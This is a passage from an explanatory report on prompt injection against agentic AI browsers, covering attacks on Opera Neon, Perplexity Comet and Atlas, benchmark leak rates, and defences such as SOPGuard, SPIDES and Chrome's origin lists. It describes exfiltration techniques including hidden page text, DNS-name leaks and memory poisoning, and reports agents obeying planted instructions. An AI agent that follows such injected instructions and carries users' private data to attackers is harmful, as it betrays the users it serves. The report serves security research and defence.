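The attack on Opera Neon is the simplest example because it involved only two sites, the attacker's and Opera's. Chaikin and Sahib gave its path as "attacker website → auth.opera.com → attacker website" and called it a cross-origin leak. The table compares the agent's steps with what a script on the attacker's page could have done, based on how browsers generally work.

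| What Neon's agent did | What the browser checks | Could a script on the attacker's page do the same? |
|---|---|---|
| Read the attacker's page, including the transparent text | No origins to compare, since only one site is involved | Yes |
| Opened the user's Opera account page | Whether the connection is secure, but not whose idea the visit was | Yes, it could open the page in a new tab |
| Read the email address on that page | The origin of any script that asks for the data | No |
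| Sent the email address to the attacker's server | Very little, since pages may generally send data to other origins | Yes, if it had the address |

The same-origin policy would have stopped a script only when it tried to read the email address. Wang and colleagues describe the check as a comparison of two labels. The browser labels a script with the origin of the page it runs on and data with the origin of the page that holds it, and allows access only if the labels match. A script on the attacker's page would always fail this check. Neon's agent wasn't a script on that page, so the browser had nothing to compare. The agent opened the account page as the user would, with the user's cookies, and read it.

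CORS didn't apply either, because no script on another site had made the request. The browser therefore didn't check whether Opera allowed such a script to read the response. To Opera's server, the request looked like an ordinary visit from a logged-in customer.

Some agents gather text from many origins without any script breaking the same-origin policy. *Site Isolation is Dead*, a 2026 paper by Lee, Keum and colleagues, examined two open-source agentic browsers and seven extensions, including Nanobrowser, which Brave had looked at in 2025. The extensions put a small script in each page the user opens. Each script runs with its page's origin, so the policy lets it read that page. It then sends the text to the agent's background process, which also receives text from all the other pages. Text from different origins mixes there, outside the pages that the policy separates. Neon's code isn't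 public, and its agent may read pages differently.

Security researchers call a program in this position a confused deputy, because someone without its legitimate authority has tricked it into using that authority. *The Agent Clicks Approve*, a study published in October 2026, notes that other researchers already describe browser agents this way. It also reports that text injected into a page made agents authorise access that the user's task didn't mention. A permission prompt therefore protects the user only if the agent can't answer it.

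The same-origin policy never stopped con artists from tricking people into carrying data between sites either. In a University of Washington news release, computer scientist David Kohlbrenner described attacks on agents as "the same attacks you would do against a human, but tailored for machines". An agent replaces the person's judgement with a model's. The model may read text the person can't see, and an attacker can try one payload on everyone who uses the same browser.

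### Four ways for data to move

In January 2026, Trail of Bits published a more general account of these attacks. It divided an agentic browser into four trust zones: the agent's conversation, the outside servers that run the model, the websites the user visits, and the rest of the internet. Each website is also treated as its own zone. Every tool the agent uses moves data between zones, and Trail of Bits named four kinds of harmful movement.

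| Trail of Bits' name | Where the data moves | Example from its tests |
|---|---|---|
| INJECTION | From the internet into the conversation | A PDF planted a false claim that the agent repeated |
| CTX_IN | From a website into the conversation | The agent read the user's name on a site where they were logged in |
| REV_CTX_IN | From the conversation into a website or the browser's records | The agent opened a login link that put the user into the attacker's account |
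| CTX_OUT | From the conversation to an outside server | The agent opened a URL that contained the user's name |

The Neon attack combined INJECTION, CTX_IN and CTX_OUT. A product can stop the theft by blocking any one of these stages. The traditional same-origin policy is closest to a block on CTX_IN, since it keeps one site from reading another's data.

Blocking CTX_OUT is harder than it looks. In one test, an agent could open only approved domains, such as Wikipedia's. The researchers told it to put the stolen word in front of the domain name, as in "leaked-data.wikipedia.org". No such page exists, but the computer still has to look up the name, and anyone watching unencrypted lookups can read it. In another test, the researchers had the stolen data combined with rare search terms and sent through Google Search. An attacker who owns a site could then see the query in Google's tool for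 monitoring searches.

In the login-link attack, the user asks for a summary, and the agent silently logs them into an account that the attacker controls. The user may then type private information into it, believing the account is their own, which gives the attacker that information without having to read another site.

Trail of Bits called using a hijacked agent to steal data from another site "functionally identical" to cross-site request forgery, an older attack in which a hostile page makes the browser send a request with the user's cookies. The comparison understates the danger, because the agent can read the site's reply and pass it on. In the older attack, the hostile page can trigger an action, but the same-origin policy normally stops it from reading the reply.

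Some agent attacks don't involve the same-origin policy. Trail of Bits sent an Instagram user a malicious direct message, and when the user asked the agent for a summary, it leaked contact names and extracts from other messages. The leak wasn't a failure of the policy, which had no boundary to enforce between the attacker's message and the private ones because they were on the same site.

Trail of Bits did not report how often its attacks worked. Its scheme explains how a theft can happen, but not how likely one is in a particular browser.

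### What seven browsers let their agents do

Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested each agent's access in late January and early February 2026, using the latest stable versions on a Mac. They built simple pages on two domains, with statements about which animals someone named Alice likes. One page mentioned cats and contained a frame that mentioned horses. In some tests, the frame came from the other domain. If an agent said that Alice liked horses, it had read the frame.

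They also asked each agent to type into text boxes. In a separate test, they told it to take any actions specified on a page, which contained instructions to enter "hello" in one box and "goodbye" in a password box. They recorded a "yes" if the agent did something at least once, and a "no" only after repeating the attempt at least three times in fresh chats. The table gives the results that matter most for moving data between sites.

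| Agent | Reads a frame from another origin | Reads a tab from another origin | Types when the user asks | Types when the page gives the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brave Leo | No | With permission | No | No |
| ChatGPT Atlas, standard mode | No | Through chat memory | With permission | With permission |
| ChatGPT Atlas, Agent Mode | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | With permission | Yes, in Auto Browse mode | No |
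| Claude for Chrome | Yes | With permission | Yes | No |
| Edge with Copilot | No | Yes | No | No |
| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No | No |
| Perplexity Comet | Yes | No | Yes, except passwords | No |

Atlas in Agent Mode, Chrome, Claude for Chrome and Comet could all read a frame from another origin and type into a page. If an agent with both abilities obeys an injection, an attacker can steal data across origins. Roesner and Kohlbrenner carried out the full theft on Atlas in Agent Mode. Their page displayed a second site in a frame and told the agent to include the frame in its summary. The agent typed the summary into a box on the outer page, and the page automatically submitted it to the researchers' server.

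The theft also worked in the other direction, with a hostile frame taking text from the page around it. This is more worrying because a malicious advert on an email site is already inside the page that displays the user's emails. An attacker who instead frames a bank's page may get nothing useful, since many private sites don't let other sites frame them or don't recognise the user's login inside a frame.

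According to the university's news release, four of the seven browsers "create ways" to bypass the same-origin policy. That count includes one browser in which a theft was demonstrated and three that met the conditions for a theft. OpenAI declined the researchers' report because it did not include a full end-to-end injection attack. The objection had some basis, since Roesner and Kohlbrenner called their injection simplified and had not tried to develop a sophisticated one. But the test showed that nothing in Atlas's design stopped the agent from carrying text between origins.

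Comet, Chrome and Claude for Chrome refused the simple injection, even though the user had explicitly asked them to do what the page said. One agent replied, "I cannot follow instructions that are embedded in web content." This is stricter than an ordinary summary requires. A few refusals are weak evidence of safety, because an attack that works 10 percent of the time will usually fail three times in a row.

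Roesner and Kohlbrenner attributed these refusals to the models' training. Firefox never gave its assistant the frame or a way to act. An attacker may find wording that gets past the training but can't make Firefox's assistant use a tool it doesn't have.

The Washington tests did not cover the route that Brave used. They mainly examined frames and tabs that were already open, while Brave's attacks had the agent leave the malicious page and open another site. Comet couldn't read an open tab from another origin, but in Brave's demonstration it opened Gmail and read the user's login code. An agent with a "no" in the tab column may therefore still be able to read another site by opening it.

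Claude for Chrome had the most dangerous ability in the study, because it could run new scripts in any page or frame. In one test, a frame from another origin contained a request to change the outer page. After the user confirmed, Claude ran a script that added the words "Summary Done!" to the outer page. The same-origin policy would have stopped the frame from making that change itself. Because the user confirmed the change, this was not a working injection, but an attacker who got past Claude's defences could run code on a site where the user was logged in.

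Memory also carried data between sites. Near the end of the tests, Roesner and Kohlbrenner asked Comet for all the animals Alice liked, and it listed seven, drawn from earlier chats and pages on both domains. They warned that a fake bank site could plant a false phone number in an agent's memory, which the agent might later give the user as the bank's real number. This attack would not require the agent to follow any instructions, only to read the page and remember the number.

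### Why Leo did well

Brave's Leo was among the most restrictive products in the study. It couldn't read frames, hidden elements or text the user had typed, and it couldn't type into a page. It could read other tabs only when the user added them to the request. In a public summary, Roesner and Kohlbrenner grouped Brave with Edge and Firefox as having "more limited agentic features but stronger security properties".

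The Washington team almost certainly did not test the agent Brave was building to compete with Comet, so this result for ordinary Leo is weak evidence about that agent. The team used stable versions, and Brave did not announce until May 2026 that AI browsing had moved beyond its test version. Even if the feature had reached the stable version by February, an agent that could browse would not have failed every typing test, as Leo did.

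In the same tests, AI browsing would probably have scored worse on the ability to act. The tests would hardly have measured its main protection, the separate profile, because the researchers' pages held no real accounts that a profile could keep out of reach.

Gifts from Microsoft partly funded the study, and Microsoft's Edge did well in it. The funding doesn't seem to have influenced the results, since the paper also reports that Edge's Copilot was the only agent that freely read several tabs from different origins. The researchers published their test pages and prompts, so others can repeat the tests.

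### How often agents leaked data

The Washington study showed which agents could move data between sites, but not how often an attack would make them do it. Wang and colleagues measured that in June 2026 with a benchmark called SOPBench. They tested five browsers: Comet, Atlas, the open-source BrowserOS, and two older research systems, VisualWebArena and SeeAct. They used six models across the five browsers.

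In each attack, the user first asked the agent to do something on a page with private information, such as a bank statement or a pharmacy order. The user then took the agent to a page from another origin, such as a Reddit thread, and asked for something harmless, such as a reply to a comment. The attacker had planted instructions on the second page for the agent to write the private information there. Wang and colleagues call this a proactive violation, and they counted one only if the agent wrote exactly the data the attacker wanted.

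The researchers combined ten kinds of private page with five kinds of destination, making 50 pairs. They had to operate Comet and Atlas by hand, so ran each pair only three times per model. Three runs are too few to tell much about any single pair, but the 150 runs per model give a fairly good overall estimate. Comet leaked the data in 61 percent of runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 67 percent with Gemini 3.1 Pro, with GPT-5.4 in between. Atlas, running GPT-5.5, leaked it in 66 percent.

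Comet had refused the Washington team's injection a few months earlier. The wording probably explains much of the difference. The Washington team labeled its text "INSTRUCTIONS FOR AGENT" and asked for two meaningless words, while Wang and colleagues disguised their instructions as ordinary page content, such as a note on how to handle a GitHub issue. SOPBench is some of the best evidence that Comet remained vulnerable in 2026. In a separate test, Perplexity's detector, BrowseSafe, missed 41 to 64 percent of the benchmark's malicious pages, depending on the site they imitated, so it would not have solved the problem.

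Atlas leaked the data in 29 of 30 runs on imitation Google Forms but in 12 of 30 on imitation GitHub pages. Forms are meant to collect information, so a request for personal details may look like part of the task. The attacker could also own the whole form page, but could add only a comment or post on GitHub or Reddit.

Wang and colleagues strengthened their attacks by automatically rewriting them. One model wrote new versions of an injection and another scored the results. The researchers then kept the best versions and repeated the process. This raised the average success rate on Reddit pages from about 20 percent to about 54 percent for BrowserOS with GPT-5.4. They did not try this on Comet or Atlas, because a person had to run each attempt manually, so the figures for those two products come only from handwritten attacks.

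Most of the pages were imitations with invented data, which kept real users safe but might have made the agents behave differently. So the team also tested BrowserOS on saved copies of real pages, where the attacks worked 40 to 100 percent of the time.

A more important limitation of SOPBench is that the user had already shown the agent the private data, so the attacker only needed the agent to repeat something from its interaction history. In Brave's attacks, the agent had to leave the malicious page, find the private data and bring it back, which gives the model more chances to refuse. SOPBench therefore shows how easily data already in an agent's history can end up on the wrong site, but not how often an attack like Brave's would succeed.

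### Leaks without an attacker

Wang and colleagues also looked for passive violations, in which data crosses between origins without a planted instruction. They used a page containing a text box and a frame that showed a private page from another origin. The user asked the agent to summarise the whole page and write the summary in the box. The agent included the private information from the frame, and the outer site received it.

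This happened in every run, with all three models and every combination of pages. The test covered only BrowserOS, and only this arrangement with a frame. When the user visited the two pages one after the other with nothing injected, Wang and colleagues saw no passive violations.

Wang and colleagues count the agent's action as a violation because the user never asked to send one site's data to another. That seems reasonable, because a person looking at a page often can't tell which parts come from a different site. One could also argue that the agent did what it was told, since the user asked for a summary of the whole page and the frame was part of it. The everyday risk is lower than the 100 percent figure suggests, since many private sites can't be shown in another site's frame.

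Passive violations matter because better resistance to prompt injection would not prevent them. A model that ignored every hostile instruction on the web would still have written this summary, and a filter for malicious text would have found nothing to block. To prevent the leak, the browser must either stop the agent from reading the frame or track where the agent's text came from, as Wang and colleagues' remedy, SOPGuard, tries to do.

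The Washington results suggest which other products might have the same problem. Atlas in Agent Mode, Chrome, Claude for Chrome and Comet can all read frames from other origins and type into pages. Leo, Edge and Firefox can do neither, so this particular leak should be impossible in the versions Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested.

### How much protection is left

Roesner and Kohlbrenner make Brave's claim more precise. They argue that when an agent can reach data from other origins, the same-origin policy protects that data only as well as the agent resists prompt injection. The policy still stops scripts from reading data across origins as reliably as before, but an attacker who hijacks the agent can get the data without a script.

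The amount of protection lost varies widely. Without an agent, a script on a hostile page could almost never read the user's Opera account unless the browser or Opera's site had a bug. With Neon, Opera found that the attack worked in 10 percent of its attempts. That is a serious loss because people expect the same-origin policy to hold every time, but "effectively useless" is a poor description when 90 percent of attempts failed. The phrase fits the results on SOPBench's imitation Google Forms much better, where Comet and Atlas leaked the data nearly every time.

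The vendor's design also determines which sites are at risk. Brave's isolated profile and Neon's blocklist leave the attacker less to steal, though they don't make the model harder to fool. Brave's phrase obscures these differences, though the company's recommendations depend on them.

Resistance to injection doesn't help against every new danger. Passive leaks are one exception, and Lee and colleagues found another. Modern browsers run different sites in separate processes, a protection called site isolation. If an attacker uses a bug to take over the process that displays their own page, they should still be unable to reach the user's other sites. In all nine products that Lee and colleagues examined, an attacker who had done this could use the agent to get around site isolation, in most cases by sending it a forged message that looked like a request from the user. In one demonstration,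 the researchers used such a message to retrieve a victim's submitted paper from a conference website.

This attack is much harder to carry out than Brave's, because it needs a serious bug in the browser as well as a visit to the attacker's page. Still, Lee and colleagues counted the Chrome bugs that let an attacker run code in a page's process, and found an average of at least one every two months between January 2023 and December 2025. Google fixes these bugs, but Trail of Bits found that many agentic browsers use versions of Chrome's underlying code that are weeks or months behind on security updates.

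## Whether to rebuild the same-origin policy for agents or replace it

After studying seven browsers, Roesner and Kohlbrenner recommended that people avoid agentic browsers for now. Researchers who expect people to use them anyway disagree about how to protect one site's data from another. Google limits which sites an agent can use during a task. Wang and colleagues want to restore the same-origin policy by requiring an agent to get the user's permission before carrying data between origins. A third group, mostly from Microsoft, thinks origin is the wrong thing to check.

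All of them assume that a web page will sometimes fool the model, so Brave's first attack on Comet is a good test of their designs. In that attack, a hidden Reddit comment made the agent read the user's email address on Perplexity's site, request a login code, find the code in Gmail and post both on Reddit.

### Limiting where the agent may go

*Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes Google's design for Chrome, which has two main parts, Agent Origin Sets and the User Alignment Critic. For each task, Chrome is meant to keep one list of origins the agent may read and another of origins where it may also click and type. The planner, the model that chooses the agent's next step, proposes origins, and a separate gating function admits those relevant to the user's request. If a page contains a frame from an origin on neither list, Chrome doesn't pass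 the frame's content to the model.

If a user asked for a summary of a Reddit thread, Chrome would admit Reddit. When the hidden comment told the agent to open the user's Perplexity account, the gating function should refuse, because Perplexity is irrelevant to the summary. If it wrongly admitted Perplexity, the attacker would still need it to admit Gmail and the Perplexity address with the extra dot, which counts as a separate origin.

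The User Alignment Critic is a second model that can veto individual actions, much like Brave's alignment checker. It receives a description of the proposed action but no unfiltered page text. After a veto, the planner tries again, and it can return control to the user after repeated failures. Chrome's agent is also supposed to ask for confirmation before it sends a message or buys something, so it should ask before posting a reply like the one on Reddit. Another check limits the URLs a model can generate to known, public ones. That should prevent the agent from sending out data in a URL the way Fellou's agent did.

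Chrome's origin lists depend on deciding which origins are relevant to a task. Roesner and Kohlbrenner wrote that it was unclear how Chrome makes that decision, or how well it holds up against malicious input. Parker answers that the gating function never reads web content. But the planner does, and it proposes the origins. An attacker could register a domain that sounds relevant to the task and put instructions to visit it on a page the planner reads. Relevance is also harder to judge for a broad request than for a summary. If someone asks an agent to plan a weekend in Lisbon, hundreds of unfamiliar sites could reasonably be relevant.

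Google also released only part of the design at first. Parker said the initial version tracked only the origins where the agent could both read and type. This fits the Washington team's finding from early 2026 that Chrome's agent could still read a frame from another origin.

Even a perfect list would leave some attacks possible. A Reddit comment could tell the agent to copy the user's private Reddit messages into the thread, which the agent could do without leaving Reddit. Chrome would then depend on the critic and the confirmation prompt. W3C's *Agentic Browsing and the Web's Security Model*, the minutes of a standards meeting in November 2025, records an argument about this. One participant thought that fixing the set of sites for each request would remove "a major chunk of the attack surface". Another replied that a shop on the list could still persuade the agent to choose a slightly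 overpriced product, and that a trick that worked on one agent would work on every copy of it. The first participant agreed but found an overpriced sweater less frightening than a shop that could read the user's email.

### Asking before data crosses between sites

SOPGuard, which Wang and colleagues built into the open-source browser BrowserOS, lets the agent visit any site but tracks the origin of what it reads. When the agent reads a page, SOPGuard saves the text in a database, labeled with the page's origin. Before the agent types text into a page, SOPGuard compares the labels on that text with the page's origin. If any label differs, it pauses the agent and warns the user, who can approve or deny the action.

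The difficult part is labelling text that the agent writes itself. If an agent reads prices on three sites and calculates an average, the average should carry all three sites' labels, even though it appears on none of them. The simplest rule would give everything the agent writes the label of every page it has read, which would be safe but would cause constant false alarms. SOPGuard instead prompts the agent's own model to identify which earlier items it used, and combines their labels.

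Wang and colleagues tested this step with data from two to ten origins. They divided the number of labels that both the model and human annotators listed by the number that either listed, so a perfect answer scores 1. GPT-5.4 and OpenAI o3 averaged at least 0.955, while the smaller GPT-5.4-mini scored lower.

An obvious weakness of the method is that an attacker who can fool the model may also be able to make it misreport its sources. Wang and colleagues tested this with injected text that told the agent to treat the current page as the only source of what it was typing. Handwritten versions hardly ever worked, and automatically optimised ones raised the violation rate only slightly. An attacker has to make the agent leak the data and mislabel it at the same time. SOPGuard can also skip asking the model for its sources if the exact text is already in its database, as it would be for a login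 code copied straight from an email.

In the main tests on SOPBench, SOPGuard reduced violations to zero. It made tasks take 2.07 to 5.79 percent longer and had no detectable effect on how many the agent completed. But Wang and colleagues don't count a transfer as a violation if the user approves it, so the zero excludes any transfers that users approve by mistake. SOPBench also measures only data the agent writes into a page. They describe a check on tools that type text but don't mention one for data placed in a URL.

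In the Comet attack, SOPGuard would let the agent read the Reddit comment and open the Perplexity account page. The first warning should appear when the agent types the email address into Perplexity's login form, because the dot at the end of its host name makes it different from the account page's. That warning might not help much, since it would show two nearly identical Perplexity addresses. If the user approved it, Perplexity would send the code and the agent would read it in Gmail. The next warning would be much clearer, because a user who had asked for a summary would learn that the agent was trying to copy text from Gmail to Reddit.

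### The case against origin as the boundary

In *SPIDES*, Zverev, Kim and colleagues (2026) argue that restoring the same-origin policy is neither sufficient nor necessary. They support each claim with a case from their tests, which they ran 25 times.

In the first case, a direct message on a social network told the agent to copy the user's private recovery email address into their public profile. The private address and the public profile belonged to the same origin, so SOPGuard detected no mismatch and never prompted for approval. The leak succeeded every time.

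The second case was harmless. The user wanted to know whether a discount on a speaker was genuine, so the agent had to copy the product's name from a deals site into a shopping search engine. SOPGuard interrupted every run, with 33 requests in total. SPIDES, the group's own system, interrupted four of the 25 runs, and never just because the name had crossed between sites.

The first case is the stronger objection, because many sites display private data and strangers' writing side by side. The speaker case shows a drawback that SOPGuard's designers accepted. They expected users to approve some legitimate transfers, such as sending a shipping address to a friend.

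SPIDES uses information-flow control, which labels data by trust and secrecy and blocks actions that would move the data where its labels forbid. One label records whether the site's owner vouches for a piece of text, and the other lists who may read it. Zverev and colleagues illustrate this with a shop page for a pair of earbuds.

| Part of the page | Shop's label | What the agent receives at first |
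|---|---|---|
| Product name and price | Trusted, anyone may read it | The text |
| Customer review containing an injection | Untrusted, anyone may read it | A placeholder, var_2 |
| Last digits of the saved card | Trusted, only the user and the shop may read them | A placeholder, var_3 |

The agent can buy the earbuds without reading the review. If the user wants to know what customers think, the agent can send var_2 to a quarantined model, which has no tools. That model's answer comes back as another placeholder, which the agent can pass on to the user without reading. An injection could make the answer false, but it couldn't make the quarantined model click anything.

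The agent can also ask to see a hidden value, but this restricts what it may do next. SPIDES treats everything the agent writes after reading the card digits as readable only by the user and the shop, and everything it does after reading the review as possibly influenced by a stranger. These restrictions can only tighten during a task.

Two rules then decide whether an action can go ahead without the user's approval:

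- **Trusted action.** Nothing untrusted may have entered the agent's context or the text it is about to use.
- **Permitted flow.** The destination must be on the list of permitted readers for all the data involved.

An agent must satisfy the trusted-action rule to click, submit a form or open a page on a site the user trusts, because the user may have an account there. It needs to satisfy only one of the two rules to type without submitting, or to do anything on an untrusted site. An agent that has read nothing untrusted may therefore send private data to a new site. The reasoning is that only the user could have caused it to do so.

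If Reddit labels its users' comments as untrusted, the agent in the Comet attack receives placeholders instead of the comments, has the quarantined model summarise them, and never reads the attacker's instructions. If the agent reveals the comment anyway, opening the user's Perplexity account would break the trusted-action rule, so SPIDES asks the user first. SPIDES therefore stops the attack earlier than SOPGuard would.

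However, SPIDES would allow every step of the attack if the user trusted Reddit but Reddit hadn't added any labels. SPIDES treats unlabelled text on a trusted site as trusted and public, so the agent would read the comment as though Reddit itself had written it. The user could take Reddit off the trusted list, which would hide the comment, but SPIDES would then treat the user's private Reddit messages as public.

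### What the 53 to 73 percent figure measures

To compare the defences, Zverev and colleagues built MicroNet, a closed network of 28 imitation websites with 470 pages. They wrote 56 ordinary tasks, 22 of which required moving data between sites, and 56 attacks. They ran each task and attack five times with each of five models. The table gives the range across the models. For tasks completed without a defence, tasks completed with SOPGuard, and attacks without a defence, it combines results that they listed separately by type of task or attack.

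| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed | Approvals per completed task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5 to 95.7 percent | 58.2 to 91.1 percent | None |
| SOPGuard | 53.2 to 73.2 percent | 58.2 to 93.2 percent | 0.22 |
| SPIDES | 0 percent | 67.1 to 86.1 percent | 1.84 |

The attack figures don't predict how often SOPGuard would fail in real use, because the tests assume what Zverev and colleagues call a Byzantine adversary, who controls a model's output as soon as the model receives any of the attacker's text. In 50 of the 56 attacks, once the injection reached the agent's main model, the test software replaced the model's chosen action with the steps of the attack. The other six planted false data instead of instructions, and for those the researchers used the models' real responses. A model's training to resist injections therefore had little effect on the results.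 The assumption is harsh, but it makes sense for testing a defence that is meant to work even when the model has been fooled.

The choice of attacks also put SOPGuard at a disadvantage. Half of them were meant to make the agent do something harmful, such as place an order, but SOPGuard was designed only to stop leaks between sites. Its high failure rate is therefore much stronger evidence that the same-origin policy covers too little than that SOPGuard is bad at stopping leaks.

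SPIDES's zero also depends on favourable conditions. Zverev and colleagues built and labelled the sites themselves, so the labels were as good as they could make them. They also simulated an ideal user who approved every harmless request and refused every one an attacker had influenced. Real people are less reliable, and Roesner and Kohlbrenner cite research showing that frequent prompts lead to less secure behaviour. At 1.84 approvals per task, SPIDES interrupted the user about eight times as often as SOPGuard. However, when the researchers added enough approvals to the other defences to match SPIDES's protection, SPIDES generally completed more tasks for a given small number of interruptions.

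SPIDES assumes that a page does nothing important until the agent submits something. In the social network case, its rules let the agent type the recovery address into the public profile and stopped the leak only at the "Save changes" button. On a real website that saves text as the user types, stopping the agent at that button would be too late to prevent the leak.

SPIDES's effect on ordinary tasks varied by model. It lowered the completion rate from about 88 to 77 percent with GPT-5.6 Terra but raised it from 58 to 67 percent with Claude Opus 5.5. The increase was partly because the provider's safety filters had been blocking tasks with visible passwords or phishing messages, and SPIDES hid some of that text. SPIDES also roughly doubled the cost of running the agent, to between $0.37 and $1.42 per task.

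### Who would label the web

SPIDES needs site owners to mark which parts of their pages strangers wrote and who may read the rest. Other proposed defences also need work from site owners. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) hides text that the site has marked as untrusted but doesn't track secrecy. In MicroNet, 4.6 to 6.8 percent of attacks got past that defence, all by supplying false data. *ceLLMate* (Meng, Feng and colleagues, 2025) has site owners list what each kind of request to their server does, such as posting a comment, so that the browser can block requests the task doesn't need.

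Zverev and colleagues compare their labels to the accessibility information that sites already provide for screen readers, and think the extra work would be small for most site owners. But accessibility information is often missing or wrong, and a missing label on a trusted site leaves the user exposed.

Some site owners may also have reasons to label content dishonestly. At the W3C meeting, a participant said that a publisher who didn't want AI agents on its site would mark all its articles as untrusted and all its adverts as trusted. Another imagined a shop that marked its normal price as unsafe and gave agents a "safe" button with a higher price. A list of trusted sites keeps out obvious criminals, but it doesn't stop this kind of mislabelling by a shop that the user has good reason to trust with a credit card.

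*Prismata* (Villa, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that tries to work without the owners' help. For each button or field, the system asks a model whether the user's task requires it, and gives the model only the task and the chain of page elements leading to that button or field. A malicious review elsewhere on the page can't influence the answer because the model doesn't receive it. A second process works down from the top of the page, looking for signs of user content such as a "Reviews" heading. It marks what follows as user content before reading it, then removes that content or makes it read-only.

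Of 90,408 pieces of untrusted content on real pages, only 1.2 percent contained something an agent could click or fill in, and about 0.1 percent did so with no warning sign beforehand. In tests with three kinds of malicious pop-up, Prismata reduced the average attack success rate from 85.5 to 0.7 percent. The completion rate for ordinary tasks fell from 29.9 to 26.6 percent.

Prismata would probably have stopped the Comet attack as Brave performed it. The injection could still have reached the agent, which would have had to read the comments to summarise them. But a summary doesn't require Perplexity's login form or Reddit's reply box, so Prismata would probably have disabled both. Prismata can't fully replace SPIDES, because it doesn't track where private data goes and it relies on a model to judge what a task needs.

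### How the designs compare and what browsers use

| | Google's origin lists and critic | SOPGuard | SPIDES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the Comet attack should stop | Before the agent opens Perplexity | At the login form, or at the Reddit reply | At the comment, if Reddit has labelled it |
| Leaks between sites | Limits them to sites admitted for the task | Asks the user | Asks the user unless its rules allow the transfer |
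| Leaks within one site | Only the critic or a confirmation might stop them | Doesn't check | Usually asks before the agent submits |
| Unwanted purchases or posts | The critic may veto them, and the agent should ask the user | Doesn't check | Asks if the agent has read untrusted text |
| Interruptions | No published figure | 0.22 per completed task | 1.84 per completed task |
| Who does the work | Browser maker | Browser maker | Browser maker and site owners, plus users who keep a list of trusted sites |

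Of the three designs, only Google's appears to be in a browser people can use. Chrome's agent, auto browse, is available to paying subscribers, but Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse* still describes it as experimental and makes the user responsible for its actions. SOPGuard runs in its authors' modified copy of BrowserOS. Zverev and colleagues have published the code for SPIDES, but they tested it with browser automation software, and there is no sign that Microsoft has added it to Edge.

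Chrome is testing flags related to SPIDES's labels as part of WebMCP, the system of website functions that Brave has also tested. Google (2026) advises web developers to flag functions as untrusted if they return users' posts or other outside text, and to flag functions with serious consequences, such as transferring money. These flags cover only the functions a site offers through WebMCP, so they would not have marked a comment on an ordinary Reddit page.

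The flags are also only hints. In its companion advice to agent developers, Google (2026) recommends limiting an agent to sites relevant to its task, as Chrome does. For output flagged as untrusted, it suggests marking off the text and telling the model not to follow instructions inside it. But Tabstack's model had followed a web page's instruction despite correctly noting its source. SPIDES uses the same kind of information to keep the text away from the agent's main model unless the agent asks for it, in which case SPIDES restricts what the agent can do.

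## How far a competitor's authorship should lower trust in the findings

Wang and colleagues wrote their own attacks, and SPIDES also uses original ones, so neither study's results depend on whether Brave's reports are accurate. Brave's claims about particular products rest on its own reports, at least until someone else checks them. In August 2025 Brave told the public that a rival's browser was unsafe while it was preparing to release an agent of its own.

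Brave's interest as a competitor could affect some of its claims much more than others. Brave chose which products to attack, when to publish and how alarming to sound. But Opera's engineers reproduced the attack Brave reported to them, so the evidence that it worked doesn't come only from Brave.

### What Brave stood to gain

Brave was open about its position as a competitor. Chaikin and Sahib began their first post with their plans for Leo and listed Brave first among those the research would help. The Decoder also reported in *Brave discovers a security flaw in Perplexity's Comet browser* that Brave had an assistant with similar problems.

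Brave also used the posts to advertise. The first one ends with praise for the company's "industry-leading privacy and security protections". In the Neon post, Chaikin and Sahib call the reach of a hijacked agent "terrifying", say this is "precisely why Brave is a user-first, privacy-by-default browser", and mention that Brave blocks trackers and ads. Blocking trackers would not have stopped the Neon attack, in which the agent read a page and then opened the user's account. The June 2026 post has only one sentence about Brave's own defences.

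The research brought Brave a good deal of publicity. On his website, Sahib lists ten articles and blog posts about it, from outlets including NBC News and Ars Technica, and says the work "shaped the conversation in 2025" about the risks of AI browsers.

Brave's commercial interest could most easily have influenced its choice of targets. The first four attacks in its series were all on competing browsers. The series includes no attack on Brave's own assistant, Leo, although an outside researcher had reported a prompt injection in Leo before Brave tested Comet. Tabstack and Cotypist fit this suspicion less well, because neither competes with Brave's browser and attacking them could hardly have won Brave many users.

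Brave also had reasons to generalise from individual products to AI browsers as a whole. A flaw in the whole category makes better news than a bug in one product, and Brave could later excuse a flaw in its own agent as part of an industry-wide problem.

Vendors, by contrast, have an incentive to understate the severity of their own flaws. Opera called the Neon attack "low-risk". It also rejected Brave's report on Neon as not applicable, and Perplexity did the same with ActiveFence's and LayerX's reports on Comet. Opera later reversed its decision, as did Perplexity on ActiveFence's report. Readers can largely ignore both "terrifying" and "low-risk" and look at what the agent took and what the user had to do first.

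### Who else confirmed each claim

The table shows who besides Brave has confirmed each of its findings.

| Brave's claim | Who else confirmed it | What still rests on Brave's word |
|---|---|---|
| Neon's agent sent out the user's email address | Opera reproduced the attack and fixed the flaw | How often the attack worked for Brave |
| Tabstack's agent submitted the conversation through an outside form | Mozilla confirmed the flaw, examined the agent's reasoning and fixed it | Very little |
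| A Reddit comment could make Comet give away a Perplexity account | Perplexity accepted the report and announced a fix | How reliably the full takeover worked |
| Perplexity's August fix was incomplete | No one directly, but ActiveFence got Comet to obey hidden text a month later | The later tests, which Brave did not describe |
| Text hidden in a screenshot took control of Comet | No one in public | The whole demonstration |
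| Visible text took control of Fellou | No one directly, but LayerX succeeded with a different page | The whole demonstration |
| Cotypist suggested planted text and the user's credentials | Its developers, according to Brave | The developers' reply, and how the credentials reached the model |

Readers have to rely on Brave's description of Cotypist's reply, but not of Mozilla's, because Mozilla published its own account of the Tabstack flaw.

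The vendors have not confirmed the screenshot and Fellou attacks. Brave later edited the October post to say it had released the details of the Neon attack, but it added nothing about a fix for the other two. The post contains recordings of both attacks, and Brave would have risked a great deal by faking them, since either company could have exposed the fakes.

Perplexity's silence about the screenshot attack is mild evidence that the attack worked, because the company was willing to dispute research in public. A month later, it called another team's findings fake. Fellou's silence is weaker evidence, because the company doesn't appear to have responded to anyone.

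Brave's competitors support its broader claim that AI browsers as a category have the problem. The day after Brave published the screenshot attack, Perplexity's security team called malicious prompt injection an unsolved problem, according to PPC Land's *Comet browser faces multiple security vulnerabilities from prompt injection*. Opera said no safeguard could eliminate the risk. These statements are less independent than they seem, because a vendor with a known flaw benefits if people think every browser has it. The National Cyber Security Centre does not make a browser, so its similar conclusion is better support.

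### Publication on the day of the Atlas launch

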